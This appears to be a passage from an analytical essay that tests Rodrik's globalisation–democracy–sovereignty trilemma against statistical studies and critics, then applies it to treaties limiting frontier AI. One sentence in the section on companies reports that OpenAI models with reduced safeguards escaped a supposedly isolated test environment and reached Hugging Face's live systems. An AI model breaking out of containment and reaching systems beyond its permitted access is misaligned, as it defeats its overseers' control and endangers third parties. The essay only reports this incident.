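roughly true for every country and year, where *G*, *D* and *S* are the three scores. If all the weights are positive, a country that gains on one score has to lose on the others. For developing countries the weights came out at about 0.35 for globalisation, 0.70 for democracy and 0.80 for sovereignty. Rich countries' democracy scores hardly moved, so Aizenman and Ito left democracy out for them and got 1.04 for globalisation and 0.47 for sovereignty. They concluded that developing countries face a trilemma and rich countries a dilemma between globalisation and sovereignty. The equation's R-squared, usually the share of variation that an equation explains, was at least 0.93.

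That figure is much less impressive than it looks. The left-hand side is always 1, so there is no variation to explain, and the equation has no constant term. R-squared therefore measures only how close the weighted sum stays to 1. For three unrelated scores it equals *k*/(1 + *k*), where *k* adds up each score's squared average divided by its variance. Three columns of random numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1 would each contribute 3 to *k*, making *k* 9 and R-squared 0.90. The regression would also give each column a weight of about 0.6, with a tiny standard error at this sample size of about 4,100. Positive weights and a fit above 0.9 are therefore close to what random noise would produce.

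The result for rich countries has a further problem. With democracy in the equation, the weight on globalisation was 0.014, with a standard error three times as large. Rich countries scored about 0.94 on democracy year after year, so democracy could act as the missing constant and bring the regression's total close to 1 with almost nothing from the other variables. When Aizenman and Ito removed democracy, globalisation acted as the constant instead, and its weight jumped to 1.037.

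In Aizenman and Ito's averages, rich countries' globalisation score rose from 0.52 in 1975–81 to 0.95 in 2009–16, while their sovereignty score fell from 0.41 to 0.29. With the published weights, the sum, which should have stayed near 1, rose from about 0.73 to 1.12. At least as the index measures it, these countries gave up fairly little sovereignty for a large gain in globalisation. Aizenman and Ito report the increase in the sum and attribute it mainly to how quickly globalisation rose.

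The sovereignty index is also an odd measure of sovereignty. It is based on the idea that a government of many parties will find it harder to pursue policies that benefit only its own country. But a one-party state gets the top mark for concentrated power, which counts towards sovereignty, and a very low one for constraints on its leader, which count towards democracy. If it holds free elections and ends up with a coalition, its democracy score rises and its sovereignty score falls, even though foreigners have gained no power over it. Many countries in Africa and eastern Europe went through something like this around 1990, and for developing countries Aizenman and Ito date the sharpest break in both indexes to 1991. So some of the trade-off they found probably comes from how the indexes are defined.

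Joining a treaty raises a country's globalisation score but does not directly change its sovereignty score. Britain could leave the EU and keep the same sovereignty score, unless the make-up of its government also changed.

The democracy index has a different limitation, because it mostly describes institutions. Under Rodrik's Golden Straitjacket, countries keep their democratic institutions but lose their policy choices, so one would expect rich countries' scores to stay flat whether he is right or wrong. The Greek data stop in 2011, four years before the bailout referendum, but Greece kept holding free elections and its score would probably have stayed high anyway. Aizenman and Ito warn that their index is coarse and may miss the recent decline of democracy in countries such as the United States and Hungary.

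Funke and Zhong (2020), in *The political globalisation trilemma revisited*, measured sovereignty more directly. They based their score on the number of multilateral treaties a country had signed, the number of international organisations it belonged to and the variety of its treaty partners, then inverted the result so that a country with few commitments scores high. They measured economic globalisation with an index of legal openness, covering tariffs, trade agreements and controls on investment and capital, and democracy with an index based on expert surveys, which also covers the courts, parliament and individual rights. Each score runs from 1 to 10, and the data cover 165 countries from 2006 to 2017.

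They fitted an error-correction model, which suits variables that drift over the years but may be tied together in the long run. In simplified form,

change in *S* = *φ* × (last year's *S* − the long-run value of *S* implied by *G* and *D*) + short-run effects

If *φ* is negative, a country whose sovereignty is above its long-run value tends to move back down. Funke and Zhong estimated *φ* at −0.33, so about a third of any gap closes each year. In the long run, a one-point increase in economic globalisation was associated with 0.18 points less sovereignty, and a one-point increase in democracy with 0.13 points less. Funke and Zhong report the same kind of long-run relationship in the journal version, *The political globalization trilemma revisited* (2024), and interpret it as support for Rodrik.

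The results support only a mild trade-off. A country that moved from the lowest to the highest score on both globalisation and democracy would be expected to lose about 2.8 of a possible 9 points of sovereignty. The results are compatible with a country scoring fairly well on all three.

Even this depends on the method. In the 2020 version, Funke and Zhong tried three estimators, and only one gave significant long-run results. It assumes that long-run slopes are the same everywhere but lets each country adjust at its own speed. An estimator that also assumed the same speed of adjustment everywhere found smaller slopes that were not significant. They preferred the one with significant results because a test found no significant difference between it and the others. But with twelve yearly observations per country, the estimates that let slopes vary are so imprecise that the test would rarely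 find a difference. Funke and Zhong also removed thirteen countries as outliers, including Singapore, Hong Kong and the United Arab Emirates, which are among the more interesting cases for this argument because they are very open economies but not full democracies.

The cross-country data for 2017 are harder to reconcile with a trilemma. After controlling for sovereignty, countries with more open economies were more democratic. Under a strict trilemma, a country that opens its economy while keeping the same degree of sovereignty should become less democratic. Rich countries may tend to be both open and democratic for other reasons, but in that case the data cannot show the trade-off either.

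Funke and Zhong attribute their disagreement with Aizenman and Ito to the choice of democracy index, since their own captures gradual declines in democracy such as those in Poland and Turkey. The sovereignty indexes differ at least as much. Aizenman and Ito count a new treaty as globalisation, while Funke and Zhong count it as lost sovereignty. Neither team measured whether governments do what voters want, the most important part of Rodrik's definition. A better test would measure whether policy changes less after an election in a deeply integrated country than in a less integrated one.

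#### Switzerland

Funke and Zhong single out Switzerland as a country that seems to achieve all three goals. It votes on national questions several times a year, sells into the EU's single market with few restrictions, and has stayed out of the EU. In February 2014, though, 50.3% of its voters approved annual limits on immigration, which would have broken its agreement with the EU on free movement of people. Under its terms, ending that agreement would also have ended six others on market access. In December 2016 the Swiss parliament passed a much weaker law, which mainly gave local jobseekers early access to certain vacancies.

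The law of 2016 did not give Swiss voters what they had asked for, because that would have lost them access to the single market. But in 2020 they had the chance to end free movement outright, and 61.7% voted against it. Switzerland achieves much of all three goals, and its voters can still trade one for another, but the 2016 law showed that they can't have all three in full.

### Objections to the triangle itself

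Several critics think the trilemma's concepts are flawed, which no index would fix. Bertram (2010), in *Rodrik's trilemma and the OBR*, pointed out that if sovereignty is a legal status and democracy means regular elections, it is hard to see why either should conflict with globalisation. This is right, and it is why it matters so much that Rodrik's 2000 paper defined mass politics as requiring institutions to respond to voters. He later wrote simply of "democracy", which made the claim more memorable but also easier to refute.

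Palley (2021), in *National Policy Space*, reexamined the corners of the triangle by separating formal from effective sovereignty, and the process of democracy from its content. A country on the gold standard gave up control of its exchange rate, so its effective sovereignty shrank, even though the trilemma counts it as keeping the nation-state. A country that accepts global rules may gain more influence over what happens at home than it had before if it can vote on those rules, even though the trilemma counts it as losing the nation-state. Global rule-making may preserve democracy in some sense, but it submerges national voters in a much larger electorate. On this view, every arrangement weakens all three goals to some degree, so none fully preserves two of them.

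Palley concludes that integration has no inevitable consequences for sovereignty or democracy, but his distinctions do not support so strong a conclusion. They show that Rodrik's labels are too neat, but a government that has signed away a policy still cannot adopt it, whatever the loss is called.

Palley's other main objection is that the triangle leaves out an option. In Rodrik's triangle, nation-states integrate by competing to please investors, and high common standards appear only once a global government exists. Palley argues that nation-states could negotiate deep integration on different terms, with enforceable labour and environmental standards, managed capital flows and limits on tax competition. He pictures the outcomes a government can achieve as a frontier running from social democratic policies to free-market ones. Integration can twist the frontier, making some policies harder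 and others easier. For example, letting investors sue governments over regulation makes left-wing policies harder, while a common minimum corporate tax makes them easier because companies gain less by shifting profits abroad.

Negotiated integration exists, though Rodrik's original triangle has no good place for it. In 2021 more than 130 governments agreed on a minimum corporate tax of 15%, which limits a parliament that wants to tax at 5% and helps one that wants to tax at 25%. But in June 2025, under pressure from Washington, the G7 countries agreed to exempt American multinationals from the agreement's main rules. The terms of negotiated integration depend on which countries are strong enough to get exceptions.

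High standards also bind voters who don't want them. Palley accepts that whether integration creates a dilemma depends on one's political preferences, since people who get the version they like will see no problem. But majorities change, and a social democratic agreement would frustrate a later free-market majority just as a free-market agreement frustrates the left. Palley's option therefore changes who has reason to complain without removing the conflict.

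He cites post-war Europe as evidence that social democratic integration strengthens democracy. But governments there ran their own welfare states, many kept capital controls, and the common market mostly covered goods and farming. That looks more like the Bretton Woods compromise than deep integration, so it fits Rodrik's account at least as well as his own.

Palley also improves on the trilemma by arguing that a country can lose room for manoeuvre without integrating. If its neighbours open up to mobile capital and cut their taxes, it will find its own taxes harder to collect even though it has signed no agreement. Rodrik's triangle treats integration as something a country chooses, but often the country has no choice.

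Trade agreements also create lock-in. Once one is in place, firms build supply chains around it and lobby to keep it, while factories that competed with imports close and their unions disappear, so leaving gets more expensive every year. Voters put up with an arrangement they dislike until staying seems worse than leaving, and then they leave suddenly. Palley gives Brexit as an example. Lock-in weakens his claim that nothing is inevitable, because an agreement that voters could easily have refused may be very hard for them to leave twenty years later.

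Stein (2016), in *The great trilemma*, treated the trilemma as a set of pressures. Sovereign democracies hold back globalisation, globalisation among sovereign states produces a democratic deficit, and globalisation among democracies pushes them to limit sovereignty. Politics is then largely an argument about which of the three to restrain. This is closer to how governments behave than an impossibility theorem is, since they usually restrain all three a little.

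Free traders make a more basic complaint. A review of Rodrik's *Straight Talk on Trade* from the Cato Institute, an American think tank that favours free markets, argues that free trade needs no common government, because a country can drop its own barriers. That is true, and its parliament could restore them with an ordinary vote. But dropping tariffs does not remove other countries' barriers or differences in product rules and contract law, and Rodrik was writing about an economy without any of these. The reviewer also accepts that freer trade makes it harder for a government to control the economy, and regards this as an advantage.

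#### Do dictators escape?

Martin Sandbu, a *Financial Times* columnist, asked whether integration limits a dictatorship any less than a democracy. If it doesn't, the conflict is between integration and national choice in general, and democracy has no special place in the trilemma. Rodrik replied in March 2016, in a post that Equitable Growth's *Must-read* quotes at length. He accepted the point for some dictatorships. But he argued that if a narrow elite of investors and professionals runs a country, integration may give that elite more ways to get what it wants, and that integration mostly restricts voters who want something different.

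The currency crises in Chile and Argentina suggest that both have a point. Chile's military government fixed the peso to the dollar in 1979 and had to abandon the rate three years later, in a slump that cut output by about 14%. Argentina, by then a democracy, lost its own dollar peg in the crisis of 2001–02. Open capital markets broke both pegs, one under a military government and the other under an elected one. But Chile's dictator, Augusto Pinochet, stayed in office for almost eight more years, while Argentina's elected president, Fernando de la Rúa, resigned within days of mass protests. Integration limits dictators too, but they can more easily ignore the people it hurts.

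Sandbu also objected that governments exercise self-determination when they negotiate rules together. Rodrik answered that a rule does not become democratically legitimate just because an elected government accepted it, and that parliaments often vote a trade agreement up or down with little discussion because it is an international agreement. The economist Brad DeLong, who posted the exchange, leaned towards Sandbu. He thought that Rodrik was arguing too abstractly, and that what a country gains from its partners' openness and loses through its own has to be judged case by case.

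Later that year Sandbu (2016), in *Free Lunch*, distinguished between two kinds of international body. Some let democracies agree on a common policy and update it together, as in his example of the EU. Others exist to make democratic changes harder, such as the tribunals in which foreign investors can sue governments. This distinction is probably more useful than either side's general position. Sandbu added that voters sometimes need joint decisions to have any control at all, as with refugees or climate change, and that leaders who blame globalisation for everything excuse their poor use of the powers they still have.

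### Rodrik's change of mind

Rodrik was also changing his position. He recalls in *A New Trilemma Haunts the World Economy* that in 2000 he thought the nation-state would give way in the long run. By his 2011 book *The Globalization Paradox*, he was arguing for limits on integration, though he still hoped that Europe could combine a single market with democracy at the European level. He gave up that hope in 2016, when he wrote in Social Europe's *Brexit and the Globalization Trilemma* that he had been wrong and blamed Germany for not using the Greek crisis to move towards political union.

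If global democracy is not coming, the practical question is which matters need global rules. Rodrik (2021) argues in *The Right Scope of Global Governance and Democracy Enhancement* that most do not. He says a policy's effects on other countries are not enough to justify global rules, because almost every policy has such effects. Spending on schools, for example, changes what a country exports, and speed limits change the world price of oil.

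He sees a strong case for binding rules in two situations. One is a global public good, such as a stable climate, where each country bears the full cost of its efforts and gets only a small part of the benefit. The other is a beggar-thy-neighbour policy, which helps a country only by harming others and wastes resources. Suppose a tariff takes $3 billion from a trading partner and wastes $1 billion at home. A country that imposes it alone gains $2 billion, but if both countries do, the transfers cancel out and each loses $1 billion. Each is better off imposing the tariff whatever the other does, so both gain from a rule against it.

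Rodrik lists only a few such policies: tariffs of this kind, international cartels, holding a currency down to run a trade surplus, and pure tax havens. Even here, some countries have no reason to sign an agreement against them, because tax havens would lose their income and cartel members would lose their profits.

He would leave everything else to national politics, including subsidies, bans on hormone-treated beef and lax financial regulation. He argues that a country that gets these wrong mostly hurts itself, and that democracies should be free to make their own mistakes. He also doubts that international rule-makers would do better. In the United States, drug companies spend far more on trade lobbying than anyone else, and much of modern trade law is about patents.

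His treatment of the 2008 crisis is the least convincing part. He says American regulators needed to understand their own national interest better, not to care more about the rest of the world. But people in Ireland and Latvia who lost their jobs had no vote on American mortgage rules. A mistake that hurts the country making it can still do enormous damage elsewhere, and that country's voters have little reason to consider the damage abroad. Even a minimal set of rules also needs someone to decide whether a policy counts as beggar-thy-neighbour, and it is unclear who that would be. When a World Trade Organization panel ruled that it could review claims of national security, the United States objected.

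Rodrik proposes what he calls democracy-enhancing global governance for the areas he would leave to national governments. International rules would cover only how a country makes its decisions. For example, a government might have to publish its reasons and hear from opponents before imposing a national-security tariff, but it would then be free to decide as it liked. He admits that this would probably not have stopped Donald Trump's steel tariffs.

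Rodrik's latest proposals, made with Joseph Stiglitz, are for a "minimalist" international order. They appear in a book that Rodrik edited with Lili Yan Ing, which Bibow (2026) reviews in *Globalization—Quo Vadis?*. The proposals assume that nation-states will remain the main political units, with unequal power among them. Twenty-five years earlier, Rodrik had expected the nation-state to fade. Countries would be free to choose their own policies, except those that benefit them at their neighbours' expense. Agreements would allow for different circumstances, aim at fairness as well as efficiency, and let governments help people who lose from them. In the same book, the historian Kevin O'Rourke warns that governments eventually abandon rules that constrain them too much, and that bad rules kept too long can discredit cooperation itself.

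### Dahl and his critics

If global federalism is ruled out, it matters whether international bodies short of a world government can be democratic. In a 1999 essay, Robert Dahl argued that they cannot. Citizens already find it hard to control their own country's foreign policy, he wrote, because the issues are remote and few people follow them. He thought controlling an organisation that covers many countries would be harder still, since it would require common media, parties and debates. Dahl expected officials and political leaders to make the decisions by bargaining instead. He did not argue against having such organisations, some of which do important work, but he thought people should count the loss of democracy as a disadvantage and stop calling them democratic.

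Robert Keohane, Stephen Macedo and Andrew Moravcsik replied to sceptics of this sort in 2009 by asking instead how membership in international bodies affects democracy at home. They argued, much as Moravcsik had in his earlier defence of the EU, that a trade agreement can help a government resist an industry that lobbies for protection, and that a human rights court can protect a minority that would lose every vote. They added that international bodies can bring better information into a national debate and let citizens reach goals that no country can reach alone.

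The case for rights is the best of these. In 1981 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Northern Ireland's ban on sex between men violated the right to private life, and the British Parliament changed the law the next year. Voters had not directly elected the judges, and one can reasonably call them guardians in Dahl's sense. But afterwards the men whom the law had threatened with prison could take part in public life on more equal terms, as democracy requires.

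The argument about special interests is much weaker. Rodrik accepts that it made sense when trade agreements mostly covered tariffs, because the groups seeking favours then were domestic producers. Since the 1990s the agreements have covered patents, investment and regulation, and the companies with the most to gain have helped to write them. An international rule may therefore protect the public from one lobby but expose it to the influence of another.

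Dahl and his critics can both be right, because an organisation may be undemocratic and still do some good for its members' democracies. Whether it does depends on what it decides and whether the members can correct it. Rodrik reached the same conclusion. He accepts that outside constraints can strengthen a democracy if voters have knowingly delegated a task and can judge the result, as they might with a central bank, but he denies that existing rules generally do this.

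### Impossible, or only costly?

In its strict form, the trilemma is nearly true by definition. If integration is complete only when no national rule hinders trade, voters in fully integrated countries cannot choose rules that hinder it. But no countries have ever been that integrated. Even American states have different sales taxes and hairdressing licences. So Switzerland does not refute the strict claim and Greece does not confirm it, because neither was ever fully integrated.

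The looser version of the trilemma, in which deeper integration takes some options away from national voters, holds up better. Voters are more likely to notice the loss when they want something new. The statistical studies are too weak to establish this version, but the case histories, from Swiss immigration limits to the Greek bailout, support it reasonably well. But they don't support the idea that each step of integration reduces democracy by the same amount. Some steps, such as a minimum tax, can give voters back a choice that competition had taken away.

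How much a given step constrains a country depends a good deal on how governments design it. Britain stopped being bound by nearly all EU law about eleven months after it left the Union. Italy left the Energy Charter Treaty, which protects foreign investors in energy, in January 2016, but the treaty covers existing investments for another twenty years. Around the time it left, Italy banned new oil and gas drilling near its coast after local protests. In 2022 a tribunal ordered it to pay the British company Rockhopper about €190 million over a field the company could no longer develop. Another panel annulled the award in 2025 for reasons involving one of the arbitrators, so Italy may never pay. But Italian voters could not have ended that risk by electing a different government, and leaving the treaty had not ended it either.

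## Whether the argument carries over from trade to frontier AI

Rodrik built his trilemma for trade and finance, and very few people have applied all three of its goals to AI. In *El trilema de la gobernanza*, a short essay in the Spanish magazine *Telos*, Cantero Gamito (2024) credits Rodrik with the idea and conjectures that it is impossible to govern AI globally, keep national sovereignty and promote democratic values all at once.

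She gives almost no argument for it. On sovereignty, she writes that international policies could threaten or strengthen it, depending on how governments carry them out, which doesn't establish a conflict. On democracy, she writes that AI could make public services more transparent but could also enable mass surveillance. These are effects of AI, but the trilemma depends on how global rules affect democracy. She also sketches two other triangles in her opening, one of innovation, regulation and geopolitics, and one of states, non-state bodies and the market. She concludes that further innovation will require giving up some democracy or some digital sovereignty, which omits Rodrik's third option, accepting less integration.

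Other writers use the phrase "AI trilemma" for different sets of goals. Risse, in *A Commentary on Why Global AI Governance is Failing Human Rights*, argues that regulation protects human rights only where a government can enforce its rules, has frontier AI within its jurisdiction and is firmly committed to rights. He says China lacks the commitment, the United States lacks the governance and the European Union lacks the technology, but accepts that one jurisdiction could in principle have all three. In Social Europe's *Democracy, Control, or Competitiveness* (2026), the UN economist Piergiuseppe Fortunato sees a three-way tension between public control of AI infrastructure, democratic accountability and keeping up technologically, and prefers to think it results from political choices. *The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty* (2026) sets AI sovereignty against environmental sustainability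 and citizens' access to affordable water, power and land. None of these trilemmas includes a binding international regime, so they can't show whether Rodrik's conflict would arise under one.

In *The AI power paradox* (*Foreign Affairs*, 2023), the political scientist Ian Bremmer and the AI entrepreneur Mustafa Suleyman argue that global governance of AI requires moving past traditional ideas of sovereignty and giving technology companies a role in it, even though these companies may not derive their legitimacy from democracy. In Rodrik's terms, that would weaken national sovereignty and democratic control to get international governance.

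### From trade barriers to shared risk

Trade integration is incomplete as long as national rules differ, because each difference imposes costs on foreign sellers. In AI safety, by contrast, the United States could limit training runs to 10²⁵ operations and China to 10²⁴ without the difference hindering anyone. Each country cares instead about how much danger the other's companies create. The goal that replaces deep integration is therefore reliable protection, meaning that every state able to train a dangerous model stays within a limit and can count on the others to do so for years.

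A disaster involving a frontier model could cross borders, so a limit has to cover every state able to build one. Restraint means giving something up, so a government will accept a limit only if it expects its rivals to keep to it after their next election or change of leader. But if each country's voters can change their own limit whenever they like, no rival can be sure the limit will last. So either voters lose the power to change the limit, or they share that power with voters elsewhere, or everyone accepts less protection.

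The step about expectations is the weakest, because countries can trust each other to varying degrees. Other members of the Chemical Weapons Convention went on trusting the United States while it missed its deadline by eleven years. As in trade, the strict conclusion holds only in the extreme case. The looser conclusion is that the easier a limit is to change, the harder it is for other countries to rely on it.

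Rodrik himself doubts that most international problems need binding rules, so it matters whether frontier AI passes his own tests. Rodrik (2019), in *Putting Global Governance in Its Place*, gives a small model of a global public good. Each country *i* chooses a policy *a*, and the shared benefit is

*G* = *γ*₁*a*₁ + *γ*₂*a*₂ + …

where the weights *γ* reflect each country's size and add up to 1. A country with a tiny weight hardly affects *G*, so it does too little. This describes climate policy well. It fits AI less well, since the United States and China between them control about 90% of the computing power behind frontier systems, according to Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity*. Neither has a tiny weight, so each has a selfish reason to be careful. Adding up the contributions is also misleading, because one country's care does not cancel out another's recklessness.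 Safety may depend mostly on the least careful state that can build the model.

Frontier AI can also meet Rodrik's other test, that a policy helps a country only by harming others. At least to the extent that countries value being ahead rather than the technology itself, two equal rivals racing for the lead end up level and have wasted their effort, as in a tariff war. So a limit on frontier training qualifies on both of the grounds that Rodrik accepts, and he says almost nothing in economic policy does.

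Most AI rules would not meet Rodrik's standard for international action. Under that standard, each country should set its own rules on matters such as biased hiring software or chatbots in schools. *What Should Be Internationalised in AI Governance* (Dennis et al., 2024) uses a looser standard, with four reasons to act internationally: effects that cross borders, companies moving to places with lax rules, governments' uneven capacity to regulate, and the need for systems to work together. Rodrik would find the first reason insufficient on its own.

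A government that cares only about its own people counts just a fraction of the damage from a global AI disaster. Americans, for example, are about 4% of the world's population. This weakens an objection to AI treaties that a sceptic could draw from Rodrik's reasoning about the 2008 financial crisis, which is that countries already have a reason to be careful because a disaster would kill their own citizens too. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models two players in a race for artificial general intelligence. Each counts only its own loss, *D*, though the total loss is 2*D*, so both deploy too early from society's point of view.

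In the same model, the size of the disaster has no effect on when a player deploys. If a rival is about to deploy anyway, the world runs the risk whether or not the player goes first, so only the prize affects the player's decision. This result depends on the winner taking nearly everything, and on restraint by one player doing little to lower the total risk. Countries face a different choice if restraint by one lowers the risk somewhat and restraint by both lowers it a lot.

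### Two states and a limit

Suppose only two states, A and B, can build frontier AI. The chance of a disaster that kills people in both is 12% if neither restrains itself, 8% if one does and 2% if both do. These numbers are made up for illustration.

If B does not restrain itself, A's voters can choose between 12% and 8%. They cannot reach 2% through their own elections, because that also takes a decision in B. A treaty adds the 2% option, so A's voters have more real choice on the day A and B sign it.

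Whether they need a treaty to get there depends on how many percentage points of disaster risk voters would accept to avoid the lost growth and delayed medical research that restraint would bring. If B races, A's restraint lowers the risk by 4 points, from 12% to 8%. If B restrains itself, A's restraint lowers it by 6 points, from 8% to 2%. Restraint by both lowers it by 10 points compared with a race.

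| Cost of restraint to each state | What happens without a treaty |
|---|---|
| Under 4 points | Each state restrains itself, whatever the other does |
| 4 to 6 points | Each restrains itself if it expects the other to |
| 6 to 10 points | Each races, though both would prefer that neither did |
| Over 10 points | Each races, and a treaty would make both worse off |

Rodrik's conflict is most serious in the range from 6 to 10 points, where only an enforceable promise can bring the risk down to 2%. Between 4 and 6 points, the states mainly need information about each other, and inspections could provide it without either state giving up control of its own limits. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026) finds a similar situation in a model of two states and calls it a trust game. Both states prefer a mutual pause to a mutual race but fear pausing while the other races on. The table leaves out that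 restraint hurts a state more when its rival is racing, because the state also falls behind. This widens the range in which trust matters.

Suppose that restraint costs 7 points, that A and B sign a treaty, and that eight years later A elects a government that believes the experts overstated every risk by a factor of four. By its estimates, the treaty lowers the risk by 2.5 points (from 3% to 0.5%) and still costs 7, so it wants to leave. Without a treaty, it could have raised its limit on its own, but now it has to persuade B or formally withdraw. In exchange for the 2% option, A's voters have given up some of their power to change their minds.

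If the old estimates were right and A leaves, the risk to B's citizens, who had no vote in A's election, rises from 2% to 8%, or to 12% if B gives up on the treaty as well. The conflict is therefore partly between two electorates, not only between democracy and a treaty. An easy exit protects A's voters from a commitment they regret, but it leaves B's voters with less of the protection they made concessions to get.

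Published models produce very different numbers. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) puts the risk of catastrophe at 80% if two countries race, 29% if one pauses for twelve months to do safety research, and 27% if both do. A treaty for a twelve-month pause therefore lowers the risk by only two percentage points more than one country can alone. A treaty helps more by allowing a longer pause, because a country that pauses alone for more than twelve months lets the follower overtake it. A mutual pause of 24 months lowers the risk to 7% if the danger ends once the first country gets through its period of rapid AI progress. If the other country must still go through its own, the risk is 79%, about as high as in a race. Because the estimate depends so heavily on one assumption, voters could reasonably change their minds about a treaty after their country signs it.

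A binding treaty may also be unnecessary. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that each choose at every moment how fast to develop AI, from a full pause to maximum speed. The threat that both will race later can be enough to make both hold back now. Rodrik raises the same possibility for trade, but argues that formal institutions help countries settle on one of several possible arrangements and see who is complying. For AI, settling on an arrangement should be easier because there are only two main rivals, but checking compliance is harder because a training run is much easier to hide than a tariff.

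### The three pairs for AI

An *insulated international regulator* would keep separate nation-states and reliable protection. Governments would sign a treaty and let the regulator's technical staff set the limit. This corresponds to Rodrik's Golden Straitjacket. Under the gold standard, however, investors punished governments that strayed from the rules, whereas they would probably move chips, engineers and money to a country that raised its AI limit. The regulator would therefore need inspectors and the backing of sanctions, and governments would have to accept much more outside enforcement than the gold standard required.

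A *democratic federation* keeps reliable protection and voters' control. People in every member country would elect the body that sets the limit, and a new majority could change the limit. The United States would give up its veto, and its voters would be a small minority. The larger obstacle is that China does not hold competitive national elections. It could join only if the Communist Party let Chinese citizens vote freely on this subject, and a federation without China would leave out one of the two states whose restraint matters most.

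The trilemma also affects the United States and China unequally, because Chinese citizens have little electoral control to lose through a treaty. But the Chinese government can still change its mind, so American voters might bind themselves to a partner that is no more predictable than they are.

*National control with loose coordination* keeps the nation-state and voters' control. Each government would set its own limit, share test results, warn others of accidents and change course after an election. This corresponds to the Bretton Woods compromise, but governments would have no assurance that others will hold back. Coordination need not include every country. *Digital Disintegration* describes governments forming "techno-blocs", groups of countries and firms that jointly control inputs such as advanced chips and keep them from outsiders. Such blocs differ from Bretton Woods, whose members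 promised not to discriminate among their trading partners.

### How far AI differs from trade

A modern trade agreement can cover food safety, patents, taxes and investment law. A cap on training runs would leave all of these to national voters, along with most rules on how people use AI. On this view, voters would lose much less control than Greeks did in 2015. Governments have accepted narrow limits before with little democratic protest, as in the 1987 Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer.

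But the subject might not stay narrow. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* raises the question of how anyone could police limits on such a general technology without a global system watching every use of it. Progress in algorithms also creates pressure for wider controls. If the computing operations needed to reach a given ability halved every year, a limit meant to hold that ability constant would have to be about a thousand times lower after ten years. Inspectors who began with a few giant data centres would end up in universities and ordinary companies. And if AI came to do much of a country's research, the limit would partly determine how fast its economy could grow, which is what elections are usually about.

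An agreement is easier to reach because few states can build frontier AI, but this also makes it less democratic for everyone outside it. In *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025) apply Mancur Olson's idea of a privileged group, whose members gain enough from a public good to provide it even if nobody else contributes. The United States and China might pay for safety for this reason. Blomquist and colleagues warn that great powers acting separately could also speed up the race, and that cooperation may shrink to a few decision-makers.

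Secrecy is a greater problem for AI than for trade, where governments publish their tariffs. Some safety techniques also make AI more capable, so sharing them can spread dangerous abilities, as Blomquist and colleagues point out. A treaty body would have to keep some of what it knew secret, so voters could not fully judge whether the limit it set was sensible. But voters cannot fully judge AI companies' decisions now either, and public inspection reports might still leave them better informed, as the IAEA's reports on Iran have.

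AI also advances faster than trade negotiations. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a British government report from March 2026 that no public model had completed a simulated attack on a company network. In July, British and American testers reported that the strongest models completed a similar one in six or seven of every ten attempts. Limits on AI might need revising several times between elections, which is the best argument for letting a technical body set them.

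The need for speed is a better argument for letting technical staff tighten a limit than for letting them loosen one, because a delay in tightening could be disastrous, while a delay in loosening would set progress back by some months. Technical staff could therefore have the power to tighten a limit for a short period, and elected governments could decide everything else. The timing of the original agreement also matters, because voters who accept a treaty in the weeks after a disaster are more likely to want it changed later. *Architecture Without an Architect* (Chesterman, 2026), a review of the legal scholar Matthijs Maas's book on AI governance, argues that major changes in international institutions have needed a crisis, as the creation of the United Nations needed the Second World War.

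#### Companies and digital sovereignty

Rodrik's triangle leaves out companies. In trade they mostly lobby over rules that governments make, but in frontier AI, as Chesterman notes, a few of them decide what to build, how quickly, with what safeguards and when to release it. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models, running with reduced safeguards in a test environment that the company believed was isolated, had reached the live systems of another company, Hugging Face. Voters had no say in that test, but if a treaty moved such decisions to governments, voters could at least remove the people who made them.

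This counts against the trilemma only if voters could not otherwise have gained control. A parliament that has never regulated AI companies can still do so next year, and a treaty could narrow what it may decide. A treaty should therefore be compared with what voters could do without one, which is often less than it seems. Fortunato describes the American government and its leading AI companies as in "mutual capture", where the government needs the companies to stay ahead and the companies need its subsidies and protection.

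*AI, Global Governance, and Digital Sovereignty* (Srivastava and Bullock, 2024) distinguishes two senses of sovereignty. As an institution, sovereignty is the claim that only states hold final political authority. States defend this claim, so even a technology company richer than most countries cannot join the UN or sign a peace treaty. As a practice, sovereignty is the work of governing, which states often do with companies. The European Union regulates American technology firms to assert its authority over them, and also works with them to build its "sovereign cloud". Srivastava and Bullock therefore expect governments to seek sovereignty over AI and sovereignty through AI at the same time.

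Their distinction overlaps with the one between formal and effective sovereignty, but it draws attention to who governs. A government that relies on a company's models to collect taxes or defend its networks has a reason not to restrain that company, whatever its laws allow. Srivastava and Bullock also question whether joining an international body always reduces a state's sovereignty. They contrast "sovereignty costs" with a "sovereignty boon", in which membership lets a state do things it could not do alone. In the two-state example, the 2% option is such a boon. Palley made a similar criticism of Rodrik's triangle.

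The idea is useful, but it does not remove the conflict. Srivastava and Bullock propose a research agenda and do not try to measure whether the gains exceed the losses, which they say is hard to assess. Even if a country gains effective sovereignty, it does not regain the formal right to change the rule, which a later majority might want back.

#### States that cannot build frontier models

Most countries would give up little by accepting a cap, because they could not exceed it anyway. García-Herrero and Dutta (2026), in *Programmable Sovereignty*, use the term "N-2 problem" to mean that, if sovereignty requires being able to build AI, every state except the United States and China depends on one or both of them. This dependence had consequences in June 2026, when the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain licences before giving its two most advanced models to any foreigner. The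 company could not quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone. Businesses and governments in allied countries lost access without warning, and got it back on 1 July because Washington allowed it.

On this evidence, the trilemma hardly applies to a country like Portugal or Kenya. Its voters have no real control over frontier AI to give up, and they would gain some from a treaty only if it gave every member a vote. But Chesterman cites a 2024 UN count of the seven most important international AI initiatives, which found that only the G7 countries had joined all seven and a hundred states had joined none.

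Smaller states also have more to lose than the phrase "N-2" suggests. *Sovereign AI* (2025) describes AI sovereignty as a continuum, and most practical advice is about moving along it. Brookings' *Is AI Sovereignty Possible* (2026) recommends "managed interdependence", meaning that a country maps its dependencies and spreads the risk among suppliers and partners. Woodward and Rogoyski suggest running models on a country's own computers, negotiating guarantees of access, pooling capacity with neighbours, and keeping open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, as a hedge against being cut off. One such model is Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot presented in July 2026 as the first open model with about three trillion parameters. A strict cap on training, or a ban on releasing powerful models openly, could weaken this hedge by preventing better open models from appearing.

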